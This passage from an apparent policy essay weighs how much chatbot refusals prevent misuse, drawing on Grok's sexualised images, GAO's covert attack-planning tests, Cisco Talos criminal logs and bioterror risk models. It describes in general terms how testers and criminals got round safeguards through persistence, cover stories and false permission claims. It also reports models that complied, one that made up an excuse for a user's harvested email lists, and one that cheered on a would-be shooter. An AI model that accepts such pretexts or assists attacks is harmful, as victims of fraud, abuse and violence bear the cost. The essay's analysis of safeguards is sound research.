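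With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 either way. The gap between 41% and 65% exists mostly because CCDH also counted men and children. Its figure for women alone was close to the newspaper's 1.8 million, at almost two million according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH put it at 23,338, but its scaling implies that this figure is based on about 101 images in the sample. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add to the error.

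CCDH also didn't look at the prompts or the original photos, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may have shown invented people, or users who had uploaded photos of themselves. Both estimates count images rather than the people who made them, so a few thousand obsessive users could have produced the same total as a million curious ones. Friction would probably affect those two groups very differently.

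### What X restricted, and what happened next

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January. On 14 January it added more blocks and said it would stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

Neither step was clearly a trained refusal. Charging for a feature limits who can use it. The later block looks like a product filter, which screens requests or pictures on one service and leaves the underlying model unchanged. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the standalone Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images after X had restricted the feature. That would be surprising if xAI had retrained the model to refuse, unless the app was running a different version.

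In the second half of January, nine Reuters reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions. They often added that the person in the photo hadn't agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. By then, Grok's public account was producing far fewer of these images than before. When the reporters made similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all three declined.

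The flood of public images subsided even though anyone with the Grok app could still get similar pictures in private. This is some of the best evidence that friction stops casual misuse on a large scale. Many of the people involved had presumably never looked for a way to undress strangers in photos, but joined in when they saw others doing it in an app they already had open.

It isn't a clean experiment, though, because the fashion might have faded anyway and users had other reasons to stop. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation into X. Also, nobody outside the company can count the pictures people kept making in the app.

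Even if many users moved to the app, the restrictions probably prevented some harm. On X, Grok made and published a picture in one step, often where the woman in it would see it. A user of the app has to post the picture separately. The restrictions did less for people whose pictures were already online. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January.

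The episode is stronger evidence that friction in general deters misuse than that refusal training does. The refusals Reuters got from the other chatbots suggest that training could have had the same effect, but those products also have filters, and an outsider can't easily tell whether training or a filter produced a refusal.

### Nudify apps as substitutes

People determined to get a fake nude have for years been able to use "nudify" apps and websites, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a nude image. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, found in 2023 that 34 providers had attracted over 24 million visitors in one month. In 2025 the publication *Indicator* examined 85 nudify sites, which averaged a combined 18.5 million visitors a month. Refusal training in chatbots can't affect these services, because they can use open-weight image models that don't refuse.

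*Indicator* estimated that the sites might be earning as much as $36 million a year. That is about 16 cents per visitor each month, so most visitors presumably paid nothing. Some may have made a picture with a free trial, which can do as much damage as one they paid for. But many probably left when they had to pay, like the vDOS customers who wouldn't switch to Bitcoin.

Nobody seems to have measured how many of the people blocked on X went to a nudify site. Probably few of those who were only joining in did, because they would have had to find a site, trust it with a photo and perhaps a card number, and then post the result themselves, without a crowd encouraging them.

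A teenager who wants a naked picture of a particular classmate, by contrast, has a reason to search, and a nudify site will give him something more explicit than most of what Grok posted on X. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), and 2% admitted making such images of someone. Those two dozen or so people are too few for precise conclusions, but they commonly described finding the tools through app stores, search engines and social media. How easily such a teenager can make these images therefore depends more on Apple, Google and Meta than on how any chatbot was trained.

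This also affects the estimate of harm. A bikini picture of a celebrity, one of thousands like it, counts as one image, and so does a nude of a 14-year-old that circulates at her school. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of images are of the second kind and that each does a hundred times as much harm as one of the others. That 1% would then account for about half of the harm.

The European Union has now targeted the substitutes themselves by banning AI nudification apps. The ban, which also covers AI-generated sexual abuse material involving children, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. Lawmakers added it to the EU's AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that came into force in July. The ban is too new to have had a measurable effect.

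The closest precedent is probably the police campaign against DDoS-for-hire services, whose effects wore off within weeks or months. A nudify site with anonymous owners outside Europe may well ignore the ban or return under another name. App stores and payment companies can't hide so easily, and casual users depend on them. If the ban makes nudify apps harder to find, refusals by mainstream image tools will also become more valuable.

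### The covert tests of attack planning

So few people plan mass violence that it isn't practical to count their requests, as CCDH did with images. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, instead had its own staff pose as attackers. In spring 2026 it tested the four most widely used chatbots, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, without telling the companies. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario involving a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid.

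According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each chatbot produced a feasible plan in less than 12 hours. In every case the investigators' prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but the investigators always got around them using what GAO called common techniques, which it didn't publish.

Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, reports that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from published sources, including academic studies, but these failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, basing each new message on the previous answer, and that worked. GAO had planned to abandon a test after 24 working hours without a result, but none took half that long.

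This fits Franco's results for copied and adaptive attacks. The refusals would have stopped somebody who pasted in a trick from the internet and gave up when it failed, but they didn't stop people willing to spend about a working day on the problem, which isn't long for someone planning to kill.

The investigators posed as novices, but they had read up on the subject, were doing this as their job, and did not risk arrest. GAO cautioned that the time needed could vary with the user's experience. A real novice might take several days or give up, but might also care much more about succeeding.

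GAO put more work into checking the answers than most jailbreak studies do. It consulted a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electricity companies. Investigators visited suggested locations, found some of the materials on sale, and checked whether buying them would trigger a report to the authorities. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The investigators didn't build anything, and they left some steps unchecked because of time and safety constraints.

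Someone with a workable plan can still fail to carry it out. Faisal Shahzad had bomb-making lessons from the Pakistani Taliban before he left a car bomb in Times Square in 2010, and it didn't go off. An assistant that answered his questions about what might be going wrong could have helped him more than a few days of lessons did, so it is only partly reassuring that instructions weren't enough for him.

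### A safe-looking answer at a time

According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. The investigators still obtained a plan, even though the failure rate by OpenAI's count was below 1%.

Repetition is part of the explanation. If each answer independently had a 0.9% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad answer in 325 would be 95%. The other part is that a plan can consist largely of acceptable answers. Questions about a city's public events or a building's layout are harmless in almost every conversation, so a developer that grades answers one by one can pass nearly all of them and miss that together they form a plan for violence.

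FedScoop describes a similar count from a company it doesn't name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers and a third got refusals, and in the rest the chatbot steered the user towards something less harmful. GAO's Kevin Walsh said the company was "almost showing off" its safeguards. About a hundred refusals gave a serious user many chances to reconsider, and would probably have put off nearly everyone who was merely curious.

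### The companies' objections

All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. Anthropic told GAO that it "designs safeguards on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated". It also disputed the comparison between models. GAO tested each chatbot only once and didn't reveal which one produced which plan, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies.

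Four successes in four tests also show only that a persistent person could often get a plan in spring 2026, not that he always could. If the true success rate were 50%, the investigators would still have had a one in sixteen chance of succeeding every time.

Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, objected to GAO's use of a paid American account. The company said such an account carries a "lower risk profile" and falls under different moderation rules. This is a reasonable point about what the test measured, but an odd defence, since an attacker can buy a subscription too. GAO had started on free accounts and paid for three of the four services when it needed higher usage limits.

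The most serious objection was that the test had no control group, so it can't show what the investigators would have found with a search engine. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges in its summary that the information "wasn't new", and attributes the danger to speed, because the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months. That may well be right, but it is a judgement, because the test didn't measure how long the work would have taken without chatbots.

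A better experiment would give a second group of investigators the same scenarios and time limit but only a search engine, and have experts grade both groups' plans without knowing which group wrote them. A third group could use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. If the search-engine group did nearly as well as the chatbot group, the chatbots' failure to refuse would have added little danger. If only the third group did as well, refusals in commercial chatbots would mostly send attackers to open-weight models.

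One company locked GAO's account, but only after its chatbot had provided the plan. Parts of some conversations also disappeared, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or a fault. A suspension that late doesn't keep the plan from the user, as a refusal would, but it could still matter if the company also told the police in time.

### Tests with no disguise at all

CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots in scenarios based on real attacks in the United States and the EU, including school shootings and stabbings. The researchers posed as users who signalled an interest in violence, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Such users ought to be easier to refuse than an investigator with a cover story, but DeepSeek gave one of them advice on long-range rifles and ended it with "Happy (and safe) shooting!"

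IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted testers posing as teenage attackers, and that one actively encouraged violence in seven of the test cases. CCDH is a campaign group that wants stricter rules, and much of what the chatbots provided may have been easy to find with a search. Still, these users met few refusals that could have deterred them, because the chatbots treated an ordinary question about rifles as ordinary even after an alarming remark.

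Better training could plausibly help here. The users gave warning signs at the start, so the chatbots had the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say models usually lack. Two of the ten chatbots also did better than the rest, which suggests that current methods can handle the task. The improvement would mostly affect people who don't think to hide what they want, but they may include a fair number of angry teenagers.

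CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, goes further, saying that a user can move "within minutes" from a vague violent impulse to an actionable plan. If he is right, a chatbot can turn a casual misuser into a determined one, and early refusals would prevent more than is implied by the formula, which treats the number of people in each group as fixed. But CCDH's researchers were playing roles, so their tests can't show whether a real person's intentions would become firmer.

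### Attackers who used chatbots

Some real attackers have consulted chatbots, and their cases are a useful check on the tests. In January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, an American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT questions related to the attack. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had repeated publicly available information and warned him against doing anything harmful or illegal. By that account, he got answers along with the warnings, so he had little need to persist. He was also in the special forces and seems unlikely to have depended on a chatbot for his knowledge of explosives.

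Federal investigators said the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had asked an AI chat program about explosives. He better fits the description of a determined novice. But prosecutors said an accomplice had sent him chemicals, so the program was only one of his sources of help. The public account describes what he looked up but not whether the program ever refused him.

Gunmen have also used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). The Canadian attack, at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026, killed eight people and injured at least 25. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content, and later found that the attacker had opened a second one. The second account is the clearest sign of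 persistence in any of these cases, but this doesn't show that the attack depended on ChatGPT, because a person can carry out a shooting without expert advice.

ABC News also mentions Anthropic's disclosure in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. Missiles are hard to build, so they could have failed because of the engineering as much as because of any refusal.

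These few cases contain no strong evidence that attackers had to work to get past refusals, as GAO's investigators had to, and no clear example of an answer that made an attack possible. Both conclusions are tentative because companies and courts have released only parts of the conversations.

The cases are also a biased sample, because police examine a person's chats after an attack. They find attackers who got answers or managed without them. Someone who asked in a rage, was refused and gave up the idea never appears in a court file. A list of attackers who used chatbots therefore can't show that refusals fail to prevent violence.

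### How much delay matters

Research on gun laws provides good evidence that delay can prevent killings. In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) compared American states as they introduced and dropped laws that make buyers wait before receiving a handgun. The laws reduced gun homicides by about 17%. Buyers who wait still get the gun, so the effect presumably comes from people who cool down or lose their chance to kill.

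But these delays typically last several days, and they apply to something the buyer needs. GAO's testers got past the refusals in less than 12 hours, and in the CCDH tests most chatbots caused no significant delay. A delay of any length also does less to stop someone who plans for months. The Tumbler Ridge attacker may have done so, given the eight months between the ban and the shooting.

How much a refusal can prevent also depends on the method of attack. A man who already has a gun and knows the building doesn't need a chatbot's help, so refusing him can at most deprive him of encouragement. A novice who wants to use a bomb has to learn how to make one, and without help he may well fail or injure himself. Refusals could therefore prevent more deaths from bombs than from guns, but only if a chatbot keeps refusing someone who asks for days, which none of the four chatbots did in spring 2026.

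A much weaker barrier can help a lot with sexual images, because much of the harm on X came from people who probably wouldn't have bothered to open another app. It can do little to protect a girl whose classmate is already looking for a nudify site.

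## Cybercrime and fraud

Refusals that work by giving an impulse time to fade won't do much to stop someone who steals passwords or runs scams for a living, because he will still want the income next week. A teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate, by contrast, may want only one picture.

### Why paid offenders keep trying

Suppose an answer is worth G to a criminal, each attempt to get it costs him c in time and fees, and each attempt has a chance p of getting past the refusal. Another attempt is worth making whenever

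pG > c

Earlier refusals don't appear in this inequality. If the answer is worth $200, an attempt costs 50 cents and one attempt in a hundred works, the next attempt brings in $2 on average, however many have failed. He should stop only if he concludes from the refusals that p is below 0.25%. If he started with no idea what p was, his estimate under Laplace's rule of succession is 1/(n + 2) after n refusals in a row, so it would take 398 refusals to bring it down to 0.25%.

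A criminal whose attempts succeed once in a hundred should expect to spend $50 before one works, while a month's access to a chatbot that somebody else has jailbroken can cost less than half that. He would probably switch to something else long before spending the $50. The price of the cheapest adequate substitute therefore limits how much a refusal can cost someone motivated only by money.

People motivated by money are not necessarily competent. Criminals earn by results, so someone who is good at one part of a job, such as sending bulk email, can buy or copy the rest. Others have hardly any skill and keep going because trying takes little money or effort.

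### What criminals typed

AI coding assistants often save the user's prompts on the user's own machine. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published an analysis of such records that criminals had accidentally exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The records came from machines running commercial tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. They show what people typed when they intended to commit a crime and didn't know a researcher would read it, which laboratory tests do not.

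Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection. It found no sophisticated techniques for getting past them. Usually, the user said he was allowed to do what he was asking for, and the model complied. The table summarises five of the cases.

| Operator | Skill | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder of a denial-of-service tool | Little understanding of programming | Repeated, but only after the model had built the basics | A limited tool, and apparent control of nearly 2,000 Android TVs |
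| Bulk emailer | Strong at email, weaker at programming | The model objected, then accepted an unverified claim | A large mailing system that kept breaking down |
| Thief of passwords and access keys | Novice to intermediate programmer | Unknown, as no conversation survives | A list of 9,180 target machines, and data from 54 |
| Attacker of apps inside Telegram | Able to set up an autonomous AI agent | The model refused, so he switched to an uncensored one | A stolen database of more than 1,300 users |
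| Operators of an automated break-in system | Sophisticated | Little or no sign of any | A series of break-ins, mainly in South-East Asia |

The denial-of-service case comes closest to the determined novice. The man said he was testing the protection on his home network. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the software, which he didn't understand well enough to fix. He already had a basic version of what he wanted when the model began to object, as he asked for changes and large numbers of devices started connecting. It kept objecting however often he insisted that the devices were his own.

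Even though they came late, those refusals made it harder for him to start a business selling attacks, whereas police closures of DDoS-for-hire services interrupt businesses that already work. Talos thought he might be able to sell attacks, but only if he could get the model to keep helping, and every repair meant arguing with it again.

Refusals can hinder novices more than experts because novices need more answers. Suppose a model grants 90% of a criminal's risky requests, at random. An expert who needs help with five things has a 59% chance of getting all of it, while a novice who needs help with 50 has a 0.5% chance. But if both ask up to three times for each thing, the novice's chance rises to 95%. Real refusals aren't independent, so the novice's actual chance would be lower, but refusals that sometimes fail are much less of an obstacle to a novice who asks again.

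The Telegram attacker kept asking the commercial model for a long time before he gave up on it. The uncensored model then did the work quickly. He had a low bypass rate and a high substitution rate, and the refusals delayed him by some hours.

A Russian-speaking fraudster who was building a scam chatbot stored a false claim of permission in a form that carried over to every later session, so he didn't have to repeat it. As with a jailbreak that keeps working, he only had to make the effort once, no matter how many victims he targeted.

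### Who is missing from the logs

Like the court files on violent attackers, the logs leave out people who gave up after a refusal, so they can't provide a bypass rate. Talos's sample consists of people who kept going long enough to build something and were careless enough to expose it. It probably under-represents people who are easily deterred, which makes refusals look less effective against them than they are. It probably also under-represents very careful people, so it provides little evidence about them.

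Finding AI on a criminal's machine also doesn't prove that it contributed to the crime. One Turkish-speaking operator hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 connected at once. He used AI constantly to maintain his servers, but Talos found no conversation linking it to the mining software. Even a model that refused every harmful request might not have protected his victims.

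Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios, "Don't trust model guardrails." Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in that advice. The cases support him on determined criminals, but they don't show that guardrails are useless against everyone else.

### Why dual-use requests are hard to refuse

A false claim of permission works because many people who make the same claim are telling the truth. Companies pay outsiders to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, and this work looks much like a crime until someone decides what to do with the results. Talos found one apparently legitimate researcher with more than 40 findings to submit. His instructions listed which systems he could and couldn't test, along with rewards of $100 to $1,600. The model rightly helped him without difficulty.

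Bayes' rule shows how little a bare claim is worth:

odds of a criminal after the claim = odds before × (share of criminals who make it / share of professionals who make it)

Suppose one asker in a hundred is a criminal, so the odds are 1 to 99. If 90% of each group says "I have permission", the odds stay the same. If the model asks for a written authorisation instead, and 80% of professionals supply one but only 10% of criminals forge one, the odds among those who supply one fall to about 1 to 800. That is a big improvement, but it turns away a fifth of the professionals, and the criminals who get through are the persistent ones.

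The models in the logs sometimes asked for proof of authorisation. When a user who seemed to be either a novice or malicious wanted to test a company's systems, the model asked for this proof and warned him that unauthorised testing was illegal. In other conversations, the user only had to repeat that the work was for a reward programme.

A Brazilian Portuguese speaker got both refusals and help. Cisco Talos thought he might be doing some genuine security consulting. The model refused to make a fake human-resources form for stealing passwords or to attack a live website without written permission. Elsewhere, he got help with password attacks after saying the site was his. One attack tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

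Better training could plausibly make models more consistent, which would help. But a server looks the same to a model whether the user owns it or has broken into it. Harmless-looking steps can also add up to an attack, as they did in GAO's tests. The break-in system in the table divided its work so that no single AI agent had the whole plan.

Developers can at least make refusals depend on the account. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This spares other users the extra refusals, but it can't affect a criminal until OpenAI has a reason to flag him. Developers can also verify security researchers and give them fuller access, so that strict refusals for other people obstruct less legitimate security work.

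### Does AI close the skill gap?

Talos found that what criminals got out of AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Novices produced things that technically worked but couldn't improve them, while experts built systems that surprised the researchers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published a month later, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop summarised it as saying that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers over lone criminals.

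The two accounts can be partly reconciled because they make different comparisons. Anthropic compares what one person can do now with what once took a team, while Talos compares novices with experts who have the same tools. If AI makes everyone five times as productive, a lone criminal can do the work of last year's team but still be far behind an expert with the same tools.

Anthropic also says that its cases aren't typical and that it picked the most notable ones, so a beginner who spent a week failing to build anything would probably not be included. Talos included people like that, which makes its findings the better guide to what novices can do, while Anthropic's report is more useful for judging the worst that can happen.

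In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier worries about what happens if the gap does close. He points out that doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to blow up bridges, but they rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them a code of ethics. A model can provide the ability without the training. Schneier doesn't expect guardrails to prevent this in the long term, because smaller and cheaper open models will be available. His argument is probably weaker for hacking than for medicine, because plenty of people learn to hack without being taught ethics.

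### What the AI companies report

Unlike Talos, AI companies have the conversations of careful criminals as well as careless ones, provided that they recognise them. Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from espionage to fake dating apps.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude at every stage of its attacks. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until it evaded detection. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

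In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it, broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. These experienced criminals could certainly have stolen data without Claude, but probably not as much or as fast.

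Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. All the hacking cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the safeguards stopped these groups. The groups may never have tried the better-protected models if the others were good enough, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it finds.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to do its existing work faster and with fewer errors. OpenAI also banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that had sought help with phishing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously written by a non-native speaker.

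In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence team reported that Gemini had refused to help a hacker linked to China, who then said he was taking part in a hacking competition. He got useful answers and kept using the same excuse. Some of the people in the Talos logs told the same lie, so the tactic evidently didn't depend on one company's training.

The Google report also shows how asking for help can expose a criminal. An Iranian group pasted in a program that contained its control server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign. Google would have learned much less if Gemini had just answered a vague question. Criminals who argue with a refusal tend to explain more about what they are doing, and this may be one of the more useful effects of refusing.

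### What a provider can't see

A provider sees only the part of a crime that passes through its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. If one company's model writes a scammer's messages and another's translates them, neither company sees the whole conversation, and no company sees it if the scammer runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

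The law firm Mishcon de Reya reasonably concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do, since they may deliberately avoid its models. The bias could be large. When a company improves its detection, careful criminals have another reason to leave. If they do, the company's reports would show less misuse even if the total hadn't changed.

Stolen accounts cause a different problem because the provider sees a real company with a history of legitimate use, and that company gets the bill. Banning one account also achieves little if the criminal has several stolen ones. One ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Axios reports that some of the criminals in the Talos logs also appeared to be using compromised business accounts.

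Even with complete records, a provider that sees a user ask for 10,000 scam messages often can't tell whether he sent them or whether anyone paid. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of each operation, but this requires guessing how the same people would have done without it.

### A rise in attacks, but not in new ones

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), staff of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers were using software intended for security testing, which runs AI agents through the stages of a break-in.

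*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Better refusals in a commercial model could affect the resellers' customers, but not people using open models.

The NCSC also said that the attackers weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them only capabilities a typical attacker could already get. This supports the claim that people who get past refusals could have done the harm anyway, but only for a single attack, because the AI agents were faster and more thorough than a person and cheap to run in large numbers. If a criminal could have broken into one company a month without AI and now breaks into five, four of those break-ins depended on AI.

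The size of the rise is uncertain. Three weeks earlier, British experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Both statements could be true if many attackers had just added AI to attacks they would have made anyway. AI agents are also easy to detect at present, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of attacks than before.

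### What lies behind the refusals now

The strongest commercial models can do far more than most of the criminals in these cases needed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building with help from a security firm. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike an earlier, easier network, Zero Energy contained no deliberate way in.

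AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and let them attack without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

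The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded twelve times out of twelve, though it might not always succeed. If its true success rate were below 78%, twelve straight successes would happen less than about one time in 20.

A real break-in would be harder, because nobody was defending the network during the test and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. But a criminal could profit with a success rate far below 100%. If victims paid $50,000 on average after a successful attack, attempts costing $168 each would break even if about one in 300 worked, before counting the criminal's other costs.

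The test gives a rough idea of how much a refusal by one of these models matters. An open model would have done most of the bulk emailer's work nearly as well. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model released earlier the same year, wasn't good enough to break into a hardened network unaided. People without elite skills currently have few other ways to get that ability, so a refusal by GPT-6.2 Astra to help with such a break-in matters much more than a refusal to write a phishing email.

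This advantage will probably be temporary. If the best open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one could match the November release of GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its estimate of the gap wasn't a prediction of whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps in ability, so catching up might take longer.

Training has made refusals considerably stronger. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would need about eight attempts to have an even chance of getting an answer, compared with one or two before.

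Having to try eight times won't deter someone who expects to make $50,000. But a long attack takes hundreds of actions, and a refusal partway through could stop an AI agent that is working overnight with nobody there to argue back. The figure of eight attempts covers only OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks, and an attacker who adapts might do better.

### Scam messages and whether they work

Fraud requires much less help from a model. In 2025, Reuters journalists and the Harvard researcher Fredrik Heiding tested whether six leading chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at older people. The chatbots sometimes refused when the request made the purpose plain, but mild persuasion or a simple cover story was usually enough to get them to comply. The team sent nine of the emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked on a link.

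Roughly a dozen people clicked, so the true rate for emails like these could easily be 6% or 18%. A click also doesn't complete the scam, and many people who click will close the page when asked for their bank details. Still, bulk scams can make money when far fewer than one recipient in ten responds.

In an earlier experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group scam emails written in a different way. A generic email got 12% of people to click on a link, compared with 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient. Emails from an AI system that researched each person online and wrote without human help also got 54%, and those from AI with some human help got 56%. With about 25 people in each group, the last three rates are effectively the same, but the gap between them and the generic email is too big to be luck.

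A refusal would hardly affect an expert's success with any one victim, because he can write an equally good email himself. It would slow him down, since he would have to research and write each one. A refusal would hinder a scammer more if he can't write a convincing email. If he had to fall back on generic messages, the results suggest he would get 120 clicks from 1,000 people instead of 540.

The difficulty is recognising what to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a phishing email can look ordinary. The Talos bulk emailer had his system send an ordinary-looking notice about a change to a privacy policy to find out which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked. There was nothing wrong with the text, but many recipients had no account with the company.

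The model described the plan as close to phishing and kept objecting when he argued about the law. When he said that the people on his lists had once been users of his site, it withdrew the objection completely and made up an innocent explanation for why the lists bore the names of other companies. Cisco Talos found evidence that his claim was false, including complaints from as early as 2009 that the site had harvested people's address books.

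The model had a reason to object only because he told it where the addresses came from. If he had asked only for the privacy notice, even a model that never gave in to pressure would have had no reason to refuse.

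## Biological and chemical weapons

A scammer who gets past a refusal may defraud a few hundred people, but someone who used a model's help to release a contagious virus could kill millions. Hardly anyone wants to do that, and most of those who do lack the skill, so a handful of people could account for nearly all the expected harm. As in the invented example of rare but large harms, refusals that turn away thousands of idly curious people may prevent almost none of that harm. Chemical weapons are a less extreme case because poison doesn't spread from person to person, but a single attack can still kill far more people than most crimes do.

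### Why novices matter most

A government that wants biological weapons can hire scientists, and a trained virologist already has most of the knowledge a chatbot could provide. A determined novice has much more to gain, because expertise may be the main thing he lacks.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, made rough estimates of this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. His model covers individuals and groups of up to five who try to start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The table gives its central estimates for a baseline and for a future in which AI coaches people through both laboratory work and attack planning.

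| | PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a suitable virus, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make one with AI coaching | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Capable people who would try each year, baseline | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Capable people who would try each year, with AI coaching | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

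Multiplying these figures gives the expected number of capable people who try, before subtracting those whom police or others would stop. At the baseline, about half of them have a PhD in laboratory biology. With AI coaching, only about a tenth do, because coaching doubles the number of capable PhDs but multiplies the number of capable people in the other two groups by about ten.

Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the coaching would raise the chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1% a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 14,000 figure is only a rough estimate, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower medians, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

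Risks this small are hard to estimate from experience. Even if the chance of an attack were 1% a year, there would be about a 90% chance of a decade without one, so a few years without an attack don't show that a developer's refusals are working.

The experts Righetti interviewed didn't think any single obstacle stops every attempt. An attacker has to choose a suitable virus, make it, get materials and avoid notice, and can fail at any of these steps. A refusal to help with one step could therefore do some good even if the model helps with the others, as long as the attacker can't find the refused help elsewhere.

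### Novices on written tasks

The worry assumes that a chatbot can make up for a novice's missing expertise. Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested this in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026). They gave biology novices eight sets of difficult tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest.

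Ten participants came from mostly non-scientific backgrounds such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions, alternating between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 had studied science or engineering and could program. They worked on coding and design problems, usually one each, with or without AI models. For the AI tasks, participants could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

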